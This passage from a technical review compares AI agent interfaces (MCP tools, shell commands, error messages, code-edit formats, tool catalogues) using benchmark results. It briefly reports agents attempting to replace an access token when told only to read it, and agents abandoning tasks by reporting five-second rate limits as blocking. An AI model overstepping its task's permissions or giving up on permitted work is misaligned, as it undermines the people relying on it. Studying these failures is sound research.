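Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the newest models in the study, performed about equally well in all four conditions, but their success rates were low. The last column gives each success rate, which is the cost of a run divided by the cost of a solved task.

| Model and interface | Turns | Tokens per run | Cost per run | Cost per solved task | Implied success |
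|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, MCP | 16.0 | 2.23 million | $2.84 | $18.90 | 15.0% |
| Opus 4.8, commands | 42.2 | 3.85 million | $3.52 | $25.10 | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.5, MCP | 22.0 | 3.46 million | $3.51 | $25.20 | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.5, commands | 45.2 | 2.40 million | $2.11 | $12.80 | 16.5% |

About five in six runs failed with either interface. With around 200 runs per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a five-point difference, which would be a third of the success rate.

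Commands took more turns than MCP with both models, partly because the agent had to look them up, but they cost less with GPT-5.5. Hou and colleagues attribute this saving to the scaffolding. Opus ran in Claude Code, which saves large MCP results to files. GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's Agents SDK, which keeps them in the session, so its MCP runs used more tokens than its command runs despite taking half as many turns.

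### Stronger models and incomplete catalogues

The two studies are compatible. Strong models did about equally well with either interface when both gave access to the same operations. Bechard and colleagues found this with `api_call` on short tasks, and Hou and colleagues found it with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on long ones. Opus 4.6, which appears in both studies, did as well with the single tool as with the terminal on ServiceNow's short tasks, but it seems to have benefited from commands when it had to search through thousands of records.

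Even a stronger model can't use an operation that its interface doesn't offer. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) tested Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 174 tasks in a simulated software company, with either a shell or a catalogue of 60 tools they had built for the company. Opus 4.8 scored 69.4 percent with the shell and 44.9 percent with the catalogue, and GPT-5.5 scored 67.1 and 45.3 percent. Letting the models combine the catalogue's tools in a program closed about a third of the gap for Opus 4.8 and none of it for GPT-5.5. On 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law, the shell's lead was smaller, at 5 to 7 points. The researchers did not test a general API tool, so their experiment doesn't show how much of either gap came from missing operations.

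The evidence that interfaces matter less as models improve therefore applies to the form of the interface, and it comes mainly from one study with low success rates. An incomplete catalogue may even hold strong models back more than weaker ones. Bechard and colleagues also tested two smaller open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 27B. The terminal led the catalogue by about 23 points with each, compared with 35 to 40 points for the four larger models. The smaller models were less able to work out API requests, so they gained less from being able to send any request.

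For very small models, a single general tool can be worse than several narrow ones. *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark* (Paschalides, Symeonides and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models small enough to run on local hardware, with between 268 million and 20.9 billion parameters. Each simulated set of functions was divided into eight to ten tools, four tools, two tools or one. Four tools worked best, with task completion 16.4 percent higher than with eight to ten tools and 33.6 percent higher than with one. With only one tool, the models had to specify the whole operation in its arguments, and in 28.2 percent of runs they finished without calling it.

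## The same actions offered as named tools and as text commands

Hou and colleagues gave both interfaces the same operations, but only the agents using text commands had to look them up. Shi, Pang and Li (2026) removed this difference in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*. They generated both interfaces from one list of actions, put the same information in each prompt and ran the agent's choices through the same program. Any remaining difference in results must come from wording and format, or from chance.

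### One list of actions in two formats

The tasks took place in three text-based simulations. In ALFWorld, the agent does household chores, such as cooling a mug and putting it in the coffee machine. In WebShop, it looks for a product that fits a description and buys it. In ScienceWorld, it does simple science tasks, such as growing an orange plant from seed. To walk to the greenhouse, an agent with named tools writes the first line below, and an agent with commands writes the second:

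```
{"name": "scienceworld__go_to", "arguments": {"destination": "greenhouse"}}
bench scienceworld go-to --destination 'greenhouse'
```

The scaffolding translates both into the simulation's own command, `go to greenhouse`.

Both interfaces differ somewhat from those in real use. The named tools imitate MCP's format, but the model writes the calls as ordinary text and there is no MCP server. The command line accepts only registered commands, one per response. The agent can't pipe the output of one command into another, write a script or save results to a file. In Arize's trials, those abilities made the shell cheaper on the hardest tasks.

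The two interfaces differ in how the prompt presents the available actions, how the model has to write its response, and how the scaffolding words the feedback. Shi and colleagues write an interface as

**I = (Φ, R, Ψ)**

where Φ is the presentation, R the response format and Ψ the feedback. R consists of a rule for writing an action, ρ, and a decoder, D, that reads it. One step then works like this:

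1. The scaffolding builds the prompt **x = Φ(C, o, h)** from the available actions C, the current observation o and the history h.
2. The model writes a response y, and the decoder extracts an action from it, **â = D(y)**, or finds none that it can read.
3. A program that both interfaces share checks the action, translates it and runs it, which produces an outcome ω.
4. The scaffolding describes the outcome to the model as **z = Ψ(ω)**.

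### Scores and token use

Six models attempted 134 household tasks, 100 shopping tasks and 100 science tasks with each interface. Household scores are the percentage of tasks completed. The shopping and science simulations give partial credit, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each cell shows the score with named tools, then the score with commands.

| Model | Household | Shopping | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
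| Qwen3-4B | 41.8 / 44.8 | 64.1 / 58.3 | 37.9 / 41.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.1 / 44.8 | 56.8 / 59.5 | 53.0 / 46.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.1 / 56.7 | 64.4 / 59.5 | 35.1 / 39.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 78.4 / 73.9 | 65.7 / 61.6 | 60.7 / 61.3 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 95.5 / 99.3 | 83.5 / 83.0 | 75.3 / 77.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.2 / 56.7 | 83.3 / 84.5 | 54.0 / 51.2 |

Qwen3-14B did far worse with named tools than with text commands on the household tasks, but slightly better with them in the shop. With named tools, it used about 55,000 more tokens per household task, because it made 57 model calls instead of 47. In the shop it used 35,000 fewer, because it made fewer and shorter calls.

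Neither interface was better overall. Commands scored higher in ten of the 18 comparisons and named tools in eight. Leaving out Qwen3-14B's household result, the average difference is half a point. Most of the individual differences could be chance. Each household task was run only once per interface, so two success rates need to differ by roughly 12 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and only Qwen3-14B's do. The shopping half of that model's reversal is weaker evidence because the difference is only 4.9 points, although the model also fully completed more of the shopping tasks with named tools (35 percent) than with commands (22 percent).

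Qwen3-14B's attempted actions failed 22.6 percent of the time with either interface, so a higher rate of rejected actions doesn't explain its poor household result. More likely, the agent with named tools chose valid actions that didn't advance the task, but Shi and colleagues don't explain the result.

The models in this experiment are mostly small or old, and the strongest of them, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, had gaps of less than four points. This fits Hou and colleagues' finding that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did about equally well with tools and commands. But newer models can still be sensitive to other changes of format. *Harness Tax for GUI Agents* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 55 desktop tasks with 126 combinations of action format, response format and history. In one comparison, Kimi K3 scored 87.7 percent with separate tools for actions such as clicking and typing, but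 32.7 percent with a single tool that covered everything. Qwen3.8 Flash Next scored 28.9 percent with separate tools and 81.6 percent with the single tool. GPT-6 Astra was much steadier. Its scores ranged from 84 to 94 percent when the best and worst tenth of the combinations were left out, while Claude Fable 5's ranged from 52 to 88 percent.

These gaps are probably larger than in normal use. The two action formats also use different coordinate systems, and an agent that wrote three invalid responses in a row scored zero without seeing an error message.

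### How early the runs diverged

Shi and colleagues paired each run that used named tools with the run that used text commands on the same task. They counted a pair as diverging at the first step where the agents chose different actions, failed at different stages, got different outcomes or recovered differently. Writing the same action in two formats didn't count as divergence. Of the 2,004 pairs, 1,889 (94.3 percent) diverged, most of them near the beginning and usually because the agents chose different actions.

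Some of these pairs would probably have diverged anyway. Shi and colleagues didn't compare two runs with the same interface, and a model can respond differently to an identical prompt. They set the models' temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, but this doesn't remove the variation. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that repeated runs of one programming agent at temperature zero first differed after a median of 56 tokens, and runs of another after 32. A different word doesn't necessarily lead to a different action, but some of these runs went on to use different strategies and had opposite outcomes.

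The agents can also act differently without harm. On the orange plant task, the agent with named tools picked "orange seed in the seed stage" and the agent with text commands picked an orange seed from the seed jar, but both completed the task.

### Wrong choices and wrong expressions

An agent can choose the right action and still fail because it writes the action incorrectly. In a shopping task that asked for men's dress shirts, the agent using text commands chose a sensible search but put the search text in single quotation marks. The apostrophe in "men's" ended the quoted text early, so the decoder rejected the command for a missing closing quotation mark. The agent then searched for "mens", which returned results, but it reached the step limit without completing the task. The agent using named tools succeeded. Named tools put text in double quotation marks, so the apostrophe caused no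 problem. The rejected command can't fully explain why the agent using text commands failed, since its second search worked.

The attempts to replace an access token on ServiceNow were wrong choices, because the task was only to read it. Such a request can be well formed, so a format check would not reveal the mistake.

Format can affect both kinds of error. Among the shopping actions the decoder could read, Qwen3-14B's share of clicks was six percentage points higher with named tools and its share of searches was six points lower, so the interface seems to have changed which actions the model chose. In the study by Hou and colleagues, switching from MCP to commands with GPT-5.4's reasoning off reduced tool-choice errors from 20 to 11 percent and badly constructed queries by about a third. With reasoning on, it reduced only the badly constructed queries.

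Fewer rejected actions did not always mean better results. In the shop, all six models that Shi and colleagues tested had a lower failure rate with named tools, by 1 to 9 percentage points, but Qwen3-8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored slightly lower with named tools than with text commands.

Shi and colleagues tested which part of the interface mattered most by trying all eight combinations of presentation, response format and feedback at 338 moments from the tasks. They sampled eight responses per combination at each moment, or 21,632 in total. In several cases the response format had the largest effect. For Qwen3-32B on household tasks, requiring commands instead of named tools raised the share of unreadable responses by an average of 84 percentage points. Yet in full household runs with commands, only 5.7 percent of the same model's attempts failed for any reason. The selected moments were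 therefore not typical, and the 84-point effect is a poor guide to how often commands fail in practice.

### Rewriting an action without changing it

Shi and colleagues also designed a repair method, DART, for actions that an agent has chosen correctly but expressed badly. It starts when an action fails without changing anything in the simulation. The agent first states an action in a neutral format that contains only the operation and its arguments. The scaffolding checks that this action is valid and records it. The agent then writes the action in the format of its interface, and the scaffolding accepts the response y only if D(y) is exactly the recorded action. If the two differ, the agent gets one chance to correct the expression before the scaffolding returns to its ordinary retry procedure.

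In one task, the agent had to select a pillow of size 18''x18'', with pairs of apostrophes for inches. The decoder treated the apostrophes as quotation marks and parsed the size as 18x18, which wasn't on the page. Under DART, the agent recorded the size with its apostrophes, lost them again in its first rewrite, got them right in the second and then bought the pillow.

The researchers tested DART only with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Scores rose in all six settings:

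| Tasks | Score, named tools | Tokens per task, named tools | Score, commands | Tokens per task, commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | +9.0 | −27,100 | +1.5 | −800 |
| Shopping | +4.4 | −11,200 | +0.8 | +4,800 |
| Science | +5.3 | −4,300 | +6.7 | +1,600 |

It is unclear how much of this comes from better expression. After a failure, DART asks the agent for a new choice and keeps it, rather than recovering the original one, so the agent can also correct a bad decision. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

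Gemini also had few failures to repair. In the main experiment, about 0.4 percent of its shopping actions with named tools failed, or three or four over 100 tasks. Even if each repair had raised a task's score from zero to perfect, the average would have risen by at most four points, less than the reported 4.4. The repair runs may have had more failures, especially since DART can also respond to actions that made no progress, but if they did not, some of the gain must be chance.

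### Strict tool descriptions

In *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (March 2026), Sigdel and Baral tested whether stricter tool descriptions and better error messages reduce an agent's mistakes. The agent had to diagnose software problems from logs, metrics, configuration files and code under three conditions. In the first, it read descriptions of its tools in ordinary prose. In the second, it got a formal schema with the required fields, types and permitted values. In the third, it got the same schema plus error messages that identified the incorrect field. They generated the prose and the schema from the same source, so both contained the same rules.

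This was a small pilot with one very small model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. The model attempted eight tasks with limits of 3, 5, 8 and 12 steps, three times in each condition. Twelve runs timed out, leaving 276.

| Average per run | Prose | Schema | Schema and detailed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that broke the tool's rules | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Valid calls that failed to run | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
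| Valid calls that didn't help with the task | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Tasks completed | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The schema reduced malformed calls by about a third, and structured coding tools have also reduced malformed commands in software bug fixing. But in this pilot, the agent mostly replaced invalid calls with useless ones. The three kinds of bad call totaled about 6.9 per run with prose and 6.8 with the schema, and runs were limited to seven steps on average. The detailed messages made no measurable difference. Since the agent never completed a task, the pilot can't show whether either change would help a model that can do the tasks.

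### When error messages improve task success

Other experiments show that precise error messages can raise task success, mainly when they contain information the agent needs and lacks. Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, had two small models play 50 text games. The agent had four attempts to write a working plan of up to four commands. If the game rejected a command, the agent received one of four messages.

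| Content of the message | Games won, Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Games won, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Basic error | 14 | 8 |
| Location of the error and rejected command | 18 | 9 |
| Location, rejected command and valid alternatives, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| The same information in labelled fields | 36 | 29 |

Nearly all the improvement came from listing the valid alternatives, and it made little difference whether they were written as prose or as labelled fields. In a subset of 15 games, agents given the basic error message won no more games with eight attempts than with four.

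The games needed only two correct steps and the message listed up to 12 possible commands, so it sometimes included the winning move. The agents in Shi and colleagues' experiment already saw the available actions before every step, so they would have gained less from such a list. A similar overlap may explain why detailed messages added nothing in Sigdel and Baral's pilot, where the schema already contained the rules.

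*Self-Reflective APIs* (Canedo and Chethan, 2026) tested error messages about rules that a model couldn't know in advance. Agents used a recipe service that required, for example, a particular brand of certified gluten-free flour. With a generic error, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 10 percent of its attempts. Describing the problem raised this to 60 percent, and adding the exact correction raised it to 97 percent. Under the same three conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 17, 47 and 87 percent, and GPT-4o mini completed 20, 50 and 63 percent, though GPT-4o mini's last increase could be chance. On a billing service, describing the problem hardly helped, but all 90 attempts succeeded with the exact correction.

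Canedo and Chethan credit the machine-readable structure of the corrections. But only the structured messages contained corrections, and Ray and Goyal's results suggest that the same corrections in prose would have worked about as well. Canedo and Chethan also wrote the rules and the corrections themselves, so the perfect billing result is less informative about services built by others.

An error message about format alone can help if the format error is the only problem. In one of Zhao and colleagues' desktop tasks, Qwen3.8 Flash Next had to add an audio file to a presentation. Without error messages, it failed because it wrote the coordinates of its first click incorrectly three times. With messages, it corrected the click and completed the task. Across all 126 combinations, the model corrected 98.7 percent of its invalid responses within three attempts, but 38 percent of the runs with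 such a correction still scored zero. In the three setups that Zhao and colleagues compared directly, messages raised the average score by 1.5 to 4.4 points. All three used the action format that suited this model, so it probably made few format errors.

Recovery advice can also make results worse. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) made GitLab tools fail, for instance by temporarily refusing requests, then gave some agents recovery advice and others a neutral reminder that they could take another turn. The advice lowered GPT-4o mini's success rate by 8.3 percentage points and made no clear difference for two other models. In 20 pairs of runs, GPT-4o mini succeeded with the reminder but failed with the advice. Each time, the agent with the advice stopped and reported a rate limit, although the limits lasted five seconds at most. The advice had told agents to report the task as incomplete if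 a step remained blocked. In a later experiment with revised advice, agents reached the correct final state in 161 of 192 runs, compared with 142 with a neutral reminder.

An agent gets no validation message when its call is well formed but wrong, or when a tool returns a misleading result as a success. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes a test that secretly changed an argument in agents' tool calls. In 376 pairs of runs where the altered calls still passed validation, the rate of wrong answers rose from 26 to 71 percent. It was rare for an agent to notice the unexpected result and repeat the call correctly.

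## Tool design and edit formats in software bug fixing

Most programming scaffoldings give the model separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, although a shell can do all three. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of whether such tools help. It evaluated a research scaffolding of the same name, from Princeton University, on SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 real GitHub issues from 12 Python projects. For each issue, the agent has to change the project's code so that a set of tests passes.

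### SWE-agent and the plain shell

SWE-agent's file viewer shows up to 100 numbered lines at a time. Its search commands list up to 50 results and prompt the agent to narrow its query if there are more. Its edit command replaces a range of lines and then displays the new version. The scaffolding checks the syntax of each edit before saving it. If an edit would introduce a serious error, such as wrong indentation, the scaffolding discards the edit and shows the agent the error.

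On a subset of 300 tasks, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0 percent with SWE-agent and 11.0 percent with a plain shell when both prompts included a worked demonstration. Without the demonstration, it solved 16.3 percent with SWE-agent and 7.3 percent with the shell. The gap was therefore 7 points with a demonstration and 9 without. The paper's summary gives a larger gap of 10.7 points, but it compares SWE-agent with a demonstration to the shell without one.

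Yang and colleagues also changed one part of SWE-agent at a time:

| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Full SWE-agent | 18.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |
| Edit command without the syntax check | 15.0% |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |

A three-point gap is only nine tasks, so chance could explain the smaller differences. The edit command mattered most. Without it, the agent had to rewrite whole files or use `sed`, a shell program for text substitution that is awkward for multi-line changes and prints nothing when it succeeds. Agents did worse with the search tool that showed one result at a time than with no search tool, because they tended to step through every match and use up their budget.

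Editing was difficult even with the special command. At least one edit failed in 51.7 percent of runs on the full benchmark. An agent that started an edit eventually got it right 90.5 percent of the time, but only 57.2 percent of the time after one failure.

Newer models do much better with a plain shell. Members of the same team later wrote mini-SWE-agent, which has no tools except the shell. Its project page is titled *Mini-SWE-agent scores up to 74% on SWE-bench*. The SWE-bench team now uses mini-SWE-agent to compare models on equal terms, on tasks that people have confirmed are solvable. The evaluation company Vals AI has also tested models with only a shell.

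The rise from 11 to 74 percent reflects better models and a different set of tasks, so it doesn't show whether extra tools still help. Finding out requires testing the same model with and without them. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports that scores improved significantly in February 2026 after an upgrade, but the upgrade changed the scaffolding, test environments and token limits at once.

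### Six tool sets and repeated attempts

*The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, August 2026) directly compared six sets of tools with similar capabilities. Each of three models tried to fix 65 issues from 25 projects, attempting each issue ten times with each set, for a total of 11,700 runs.

One set of tools was a plain shell. Another added four small tools for searching the project, showing part of a file, replacing a given piece of text and creating a file. A third added search in ordinary language, in which a second copy of the model runs shell searches and returns relevant code. Two others each added one tool, either a list for recording hypotheses or a notepad for reasoning. In the last set, the agent had no shell and wrote Python programs instead.

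For each model, the average success rate was similar with all six sets. The researchers also measured how repeatable success was, using pass^k, the probability that k separate attempts at the same task all succeed. If an agent solves a task in c of n attempts, the estimate for that task is

**pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)**

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The score for a benchmark is the average over its tasks.

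Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks ten times. The first solves five of the tasks every time and never solves the other five. The second solves each task in five of its ten attempts. Both have an average success rate of 50 percent, but the first agent's pass^5 is 0.5, while the second's is C(5, 5) / C(10, 5), or 1/252, about 0.004. Someone who needs a job done correctly every day could rely on the first agent for half the tasks but couldn't rely on the second for any of them.

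These are the pass^9 scores:

| Tools | Qwen3-Coder 30B | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell only | 0.020 | 0.266 | 0.252 |
| Shell and four small tools | 0.094 | 0.280 | 0.283 |
| Shell and ordinary-language search | 0.032 | 0.235 | 0.295 |
| Shell and hypothesis list | 0.031 | 0.265 | 0.271 |
| Shell and notepad | 0.017 | 0.249 | 0.249 |
| Python only | 0.002 | 0.249 | 0.252 |

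Only the four small tools raised the score for all three models. For Qwen3-Coder, the weakest model, they raised it to 4.7 times the shell-only score, though a few tasks account for the increase. With ten attempts per task, a task adds 1 to the pass^9 total if the agent solves it every time, 0.1 if it solves it nine times, and 0 otherwise. The published scores correspond to one task solved ten times and three solved nine times with the shell alone, compared with six solved ten times and one solved nine times with the small tools. The gain is equivalent to about one task in 65 for Kimi K2.5 and about two for Sonnet 4.5.

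The gains persisted when Xu and colleagues increased the number of attempts to 30 for the two open-weight models. Qwen3-Coder's pass^9 rose from 0.027 with the shell to 0.087 with the small tools, and Kimi's rose by 0.016. On three other sets of programming tasks, the small tools raised Qwen3-Coder's pass^5 by 8 to 16 points and Kimi's by 0 to 4.

Much of Qwen3-Coder's improvement probably came from making fewer mistakes in operating the computer. With the shell, it made about 3.1 such errors per run, compared with 0.35 for Kimi and 0.54 for Sonnet. The small tools cut its broken edits from 1.64 to 0.19 per run and its malformed commands from 0.96 to 0.01. Errors such as naming a file that doesn't exist rose from 0.52 to 0.97, possibly because the tools report mistakes that a shell command doesn't. The researchers didn't test whether these errors caused the failed attempts.

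The other additions had less effect. With ordinary-language search, agents read more of the relevant files but also more irrelevant ones, and their final fixes were hardly more varied. Agents mostly used the notepad to repeat reasoning they would have written anyway, and rarely recorded more than one hypothesis.

### How much work fits in one turn

Agents that wrote Python used up to 41.6 percent fewer turns and 56.3 percent fewer tokens than agents with a shell. Python gave them no important new abilities, since at least 97 of 100 Python actions that the researchers inspected could also have been done from the shell. But a program can easily search a folder, change several files and run a test in one turn. (Programs that call MCP tools are a separate design.)

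Qwen3-Coder's runs show why this saves tokens. The model's replies and the results it received totaled about 31,000 tokens over 77 turns with the shell, and 29,000 over 46 turns with Python. But each turn also resends the text from earlier turns. If all turns are equally long, this resending takes about 1.17 million input tokens with the shell and 650,000 with Python, a reduction of 44 percent.

The saving in turns may be smaller than the headline figure, because the paper elsewhere gives Qwen3-Coder's average with the shell as 64 turns instead of 77, without explaining the difference. Compared with 64 turns, Python saved 28 percent. Python also made Qwen3-Coder less reliable, with a pass^9 of almost zero.

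The four small tools can have the opposite effect on cost, because each call does only one thing. In a shell, an agent can search for a function, read the file and run its tests with a single line:

```
grep -rn "is_leap" src; sed -n '1,60p' src/dates.py; pytest tests/test_dates.py
```

With one small tool call per turn, this takes three turns. The stronger models combined more operations in this way, so they had more to lose:

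| Model | Operations per shell turn | Change in turns with small tools | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 1.15 | −33% | −32% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.40 | +5% | +20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.50 | +8% | +20% |

Qwen3-Coder rarely combined operations, but it saved turns by making fewer errors. For Kimi and Sonnet, the extra turns explain only part of the added tokens. If the amount of new text had stayed the same, input would have risen roughly in line with the number of turns, by 5 to 8 percent. The added tool descriptions or longer results may account for the rest.

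### Quotation marks in shell commands

Many malformed shell commands come from quotation marks, as with the search for men's dress shirts. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the GUI Paradigm*, recorded how such errors develop on Android phones. Their agents operated a phone through `adb`, a program that sends shell commands to it from a computer. An agent might try to save a note like this:

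```
adb shell 'echo "Lunch at Cafe L'amour" > note.md'
```

The apostrophe in "L'amour", like the one in "men's", ends the quoted text early, and the shell rejects the command. The usual fix is to replace the apostrophe with `'"'"'`, which closes the quoted text, adds an apostrophe in double quotation marks and reopens the quoted text. This is harder to get right when a computer sends the command to a phone, because the computer's shell and the phone's shell each remove a layer of quotation marks.

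In one task, GPT-5.3 Codex had to write a note containing "Cafe L'amour". With only the shell, it spent seven turns writing the sentence and at one point created an empty file. With a `write-file` tool, it took one turn, because the tool encodes the text before sending it and the phone's shell doesn't interpret the apostrophe. Both runs succeeded, but the shell run used 445,700 input tokens and the `write-file` run used 242,191.

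A quoting error can also lead to a wrong decision later. In another task, the agent had to add three recipes to an app's database. Repeated quoting errors kept the shell agent from seeing how the existing recipes were stored. It marked two unused fields as having no value, whereas the app stores empty text there, and failed the task. The agent with a database query tool looked at the existing recipes first and copied their format.

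Gu and colleagues tested four such tools on 116 phone tasks, each attempted three times. GPT-5.3 Codex's success rate rose from 49.7 to 61.5 percent in one scaffolding and from 48.9 to 63.2 percent in another, while its costs fell by 23 and 28 percent. The success rates of Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.7 changed by at most 1.4 points.

The researchers conclude that tools mainly help weaker models, but with the tools, Codex scored higher than MiniMax M2.7, which gained almost nothing from them. Codex may simply have had particular trouble with shell syntax. Once the tools removed much of that trouble, a larger share of its remaining failures came from mistakes such as choosing the wrong database column or unit of time.

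### Four ways to write a file change

Editing code involves a similar problem, because the model has to specify both the new text and where it goes. Suppose a file contains this function, which wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year:

```
def days_in_february(year):
    if year % 4 == 0:
        return 29
    return 28
```

The correction is to call an existing function, `is_leap`, on the second line. The simplest way to make the change is to write out the whole file again:

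```
def days_in_february(year):
    if is_leap(year):
        return 29
    return 28
```

A model that rewrites the whole file doesn't have to specify where the edit goes, but its output grows with the length of the file. The model may also change something else by accident or replace part of the code with a placeholder comment.

With search and replace, the model gives the old text and the new text:

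```
old: "if year % 4 == 0:"
new: "if is_leap(year):"
```

Search and replace fails if the model doesn't copy the old text exactly, including its spaces, or if the text occurs more than once. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) tested 97 edits constructed from the correct answers, so the model's skill played no part. Search and replace still failed on 11 of them, always because the old text occurred in several places. The method in that test changed the first match, which produced a wrong edit without an error, whereas Claude Code rejects an ambiguous edit.

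Some scaffoldings try to apply an edit even when the text to be replaced doesn't exactly match the file. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an edit tool that tries nine kinds of match in turn, starting with the exact text and moving to looser matches that ignore differences such as spacing. One requires only the first and last lines to match exactly and accepts rough similarity in the lines between. This saves the agent a retry but could select the wrong passage. Google's Gemini CLI has a model repair the failed edit, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026), which examined the source code of eleven programming agents.

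A patch marks removed lines with a minus sign and added lines with a plus sign:

```
@@ -1,4 +1,4 @@
 def days_in_february(year):
-    if year % 4 == 0:
+    if is_leap(year):
         return 29
     return 28
```

In a unified diff, the numbers at the top of each changed section give its starting line and line count before and after the change. Models often get these numbers wrong. A tool that relies on them can then change the wrong lines, while a tool that checks the surrounding text will reject the patch. Some patch formats omit the numbers and locate the change using only the surrounding text, so they can fail in the same ways as search and replace.

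Line tags are a newer method. When the agent reads the file, the scaffolding puts a line number and a short code calculated from the line's content in front of each line:

```
1:a3|def days_in_february(year):
2:f1|    if year % 4 == 0:
3:0e|        return 29
4:7c|    return 28
```

The model can then replace line `2:f1` by giving that tag and the new text, without copying the old line. If the line has changed since the agent read it, its code will usually no longer match, and the scaffolding rejects the edit. Two characters from 0–9 and a–f give 256 possible codes, so about one changed line in 256 would keep its old code by chance. The tags also add tokens every time the agent reads a file, and the model can still pick the wrong line.

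### Tests of the formats

In *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*, the security researcher Can Bölük (2026) compared three edit formats across 16 models: patches, search and replace, and line tags. He introduced small bugs into files from React, a widely used JavaScript library, for instance by swapping an operator or removing a check. Each model attempted 180 bug-fixing tasks three times with each format, working from a plain English description of each bug.

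Nearly every model did worst with patches, and most did at least as well with line tags as with search and replace. Grok Code Fast 1 scored 6.7 percent with patches and 68.3 percent with line tags, a gap too large to be explained by chance. Gemini 3 Flash scored 78.3 percent with line tags, 5 points more than with its next-best format, but chance might explain that gap.

Bölük invented the line tags and maintains the scaffolding he tested them in, an offshoot of Zechner's pi. The patches in his test used the format of OpenAI's Codex, which other companies' models may have seen little in training. Half of Grok 4's patches failed, as did 46 percent of GLM-4.7's. These results show that this format suits those models badly, but other patch formats may work better. The tasks also favor line tags, since most needed only a small change in a known file.

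Earlier tests also found large differences between edit formats. Bölük cites results from Aider, an open-source programming agent, in which changing the format raised one GPT-4 model's score from 26 to 59 percent, while GPT-3.5 scored only 19 percent with the same format. He also cites the code editor company Cursor, which found that rewriting the whole file worked better than Aider-style edits for files under 400 lines.

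In *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same model on each format, using the same examples, to reduce the effect of familiarity. The table shows the average success of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder over five sets of Python tests.

| Format | Success |
|---|---|
| Whole file | 57.1% |
| Patch located by line number, changed lines only | 14.1% |
| The same, with line numbers shown in the original code | 31.1% |
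| Patch located by line number, with three lines of context | 33.2% |
| The same, with line numbers shown in the original code | 37.7% |
| Change located by the shortest unique text | 45.7% |
| Change located by text, with at least three lines of context | 54.4% |
| Whole functions rewritten, located by text | 57.3% |

Locating edits by line number was much less reliable than locating them by text, even when the code given to the model included line numbers. Rewriting whole functions worked about as well as rewriting the whole file. The researchers suggest that complete functions are easier for models to write than fragments because models are trained on complete code.

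On 80 tasks with longer code, rewriting functions took an average of 547 output tokens, compared with 648 for rewriting the whole file, and accuracy was about the same. Training the model to choose the shorter of the two reduced the average to 482. These savings are modest because the code was still short. In a file of several thousand lines, rewriting everything for a one-line change would use far more output tokens.

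The formats also failed in different ways. The edits located by text often couldn't be applied, because the text the model gave occurred more than once. The patches with line numbers could nearly always be applied, because the researchers' program ignored the surrounding text, but they often damaged the code. An agent that gets an error can try again, though this uses another turn. If a misplaced edit returns a success message, the agent may discover the mistake only when a test fails, and a person reading the transcript may also miss it. SWE-agent's syntax check catches some of these edits, but not those that leave valid code in the wrong place.

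Cheng and colleagues used small models that wrote each edit without error messages from a scaffold, so their success rates are weak evidence about current agents. Line numbers might also still work for a model trained to use them well. GitHub's code editor assistant, Copilot, uses patches with line numbers, according to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026). Every patch has to delete at least one existing line, even if it then puts the line back, because the developers found in early tests that this reduced the number of edits placed one line off.

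Several scaffoldings now choose the edit format to suit the model. Aider has 13 formats, according to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), and OpenCode gives GPT models a patch tool and other models search and replace. *AT-AT* (2026) describes a program that rewrites tool descriptions based on records of agents' runs. OpenCode's original description only quoted the error message for text that isn't found. The new version has an instruction to read the file again and copy the text exactly, including spaces and line endings.

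## Large tool catalogues: loading descriptions on demand and calling tools from code

The agents in Xu and colleagues' bug-fixing experiment had at most five tools each. A service with a large API may publish dozens, and an agent connected to several services can have hundreds. Two methods reduce how much the model has to read. With tool search, the model searches the catalogue and loads only the descriptions it needs. With programmatic tool calling, it writes a program that calls the tools, and only the program's output enters the context window.

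### The size of GitHub's catalogue

GitHub released its MCP server in April 2025. Contributors quickly added tools, and the count peaked above 100. Project lead Sam Morrow recalls in *Scaling GitHub for your Agents* (2026) that agents became worse at using GitHub and filled their context windows sooner.

GitHub let users choose which groups of tools to load, but most kept the default settings, so the company made the default catalogue smaller. In October, GitHub (2025) cut the default to the five most-used groups and merged six tools for reading pull requests into one that takes the operation as an argument. In January, GitHub (2026) merged its project management tools, which saved about 23,000 tokens for people who use them. The server also began to hide tools that a user's access token doesn't permit, though only for one type of access token. By April 2026, the default catalogue had about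 40 tools.

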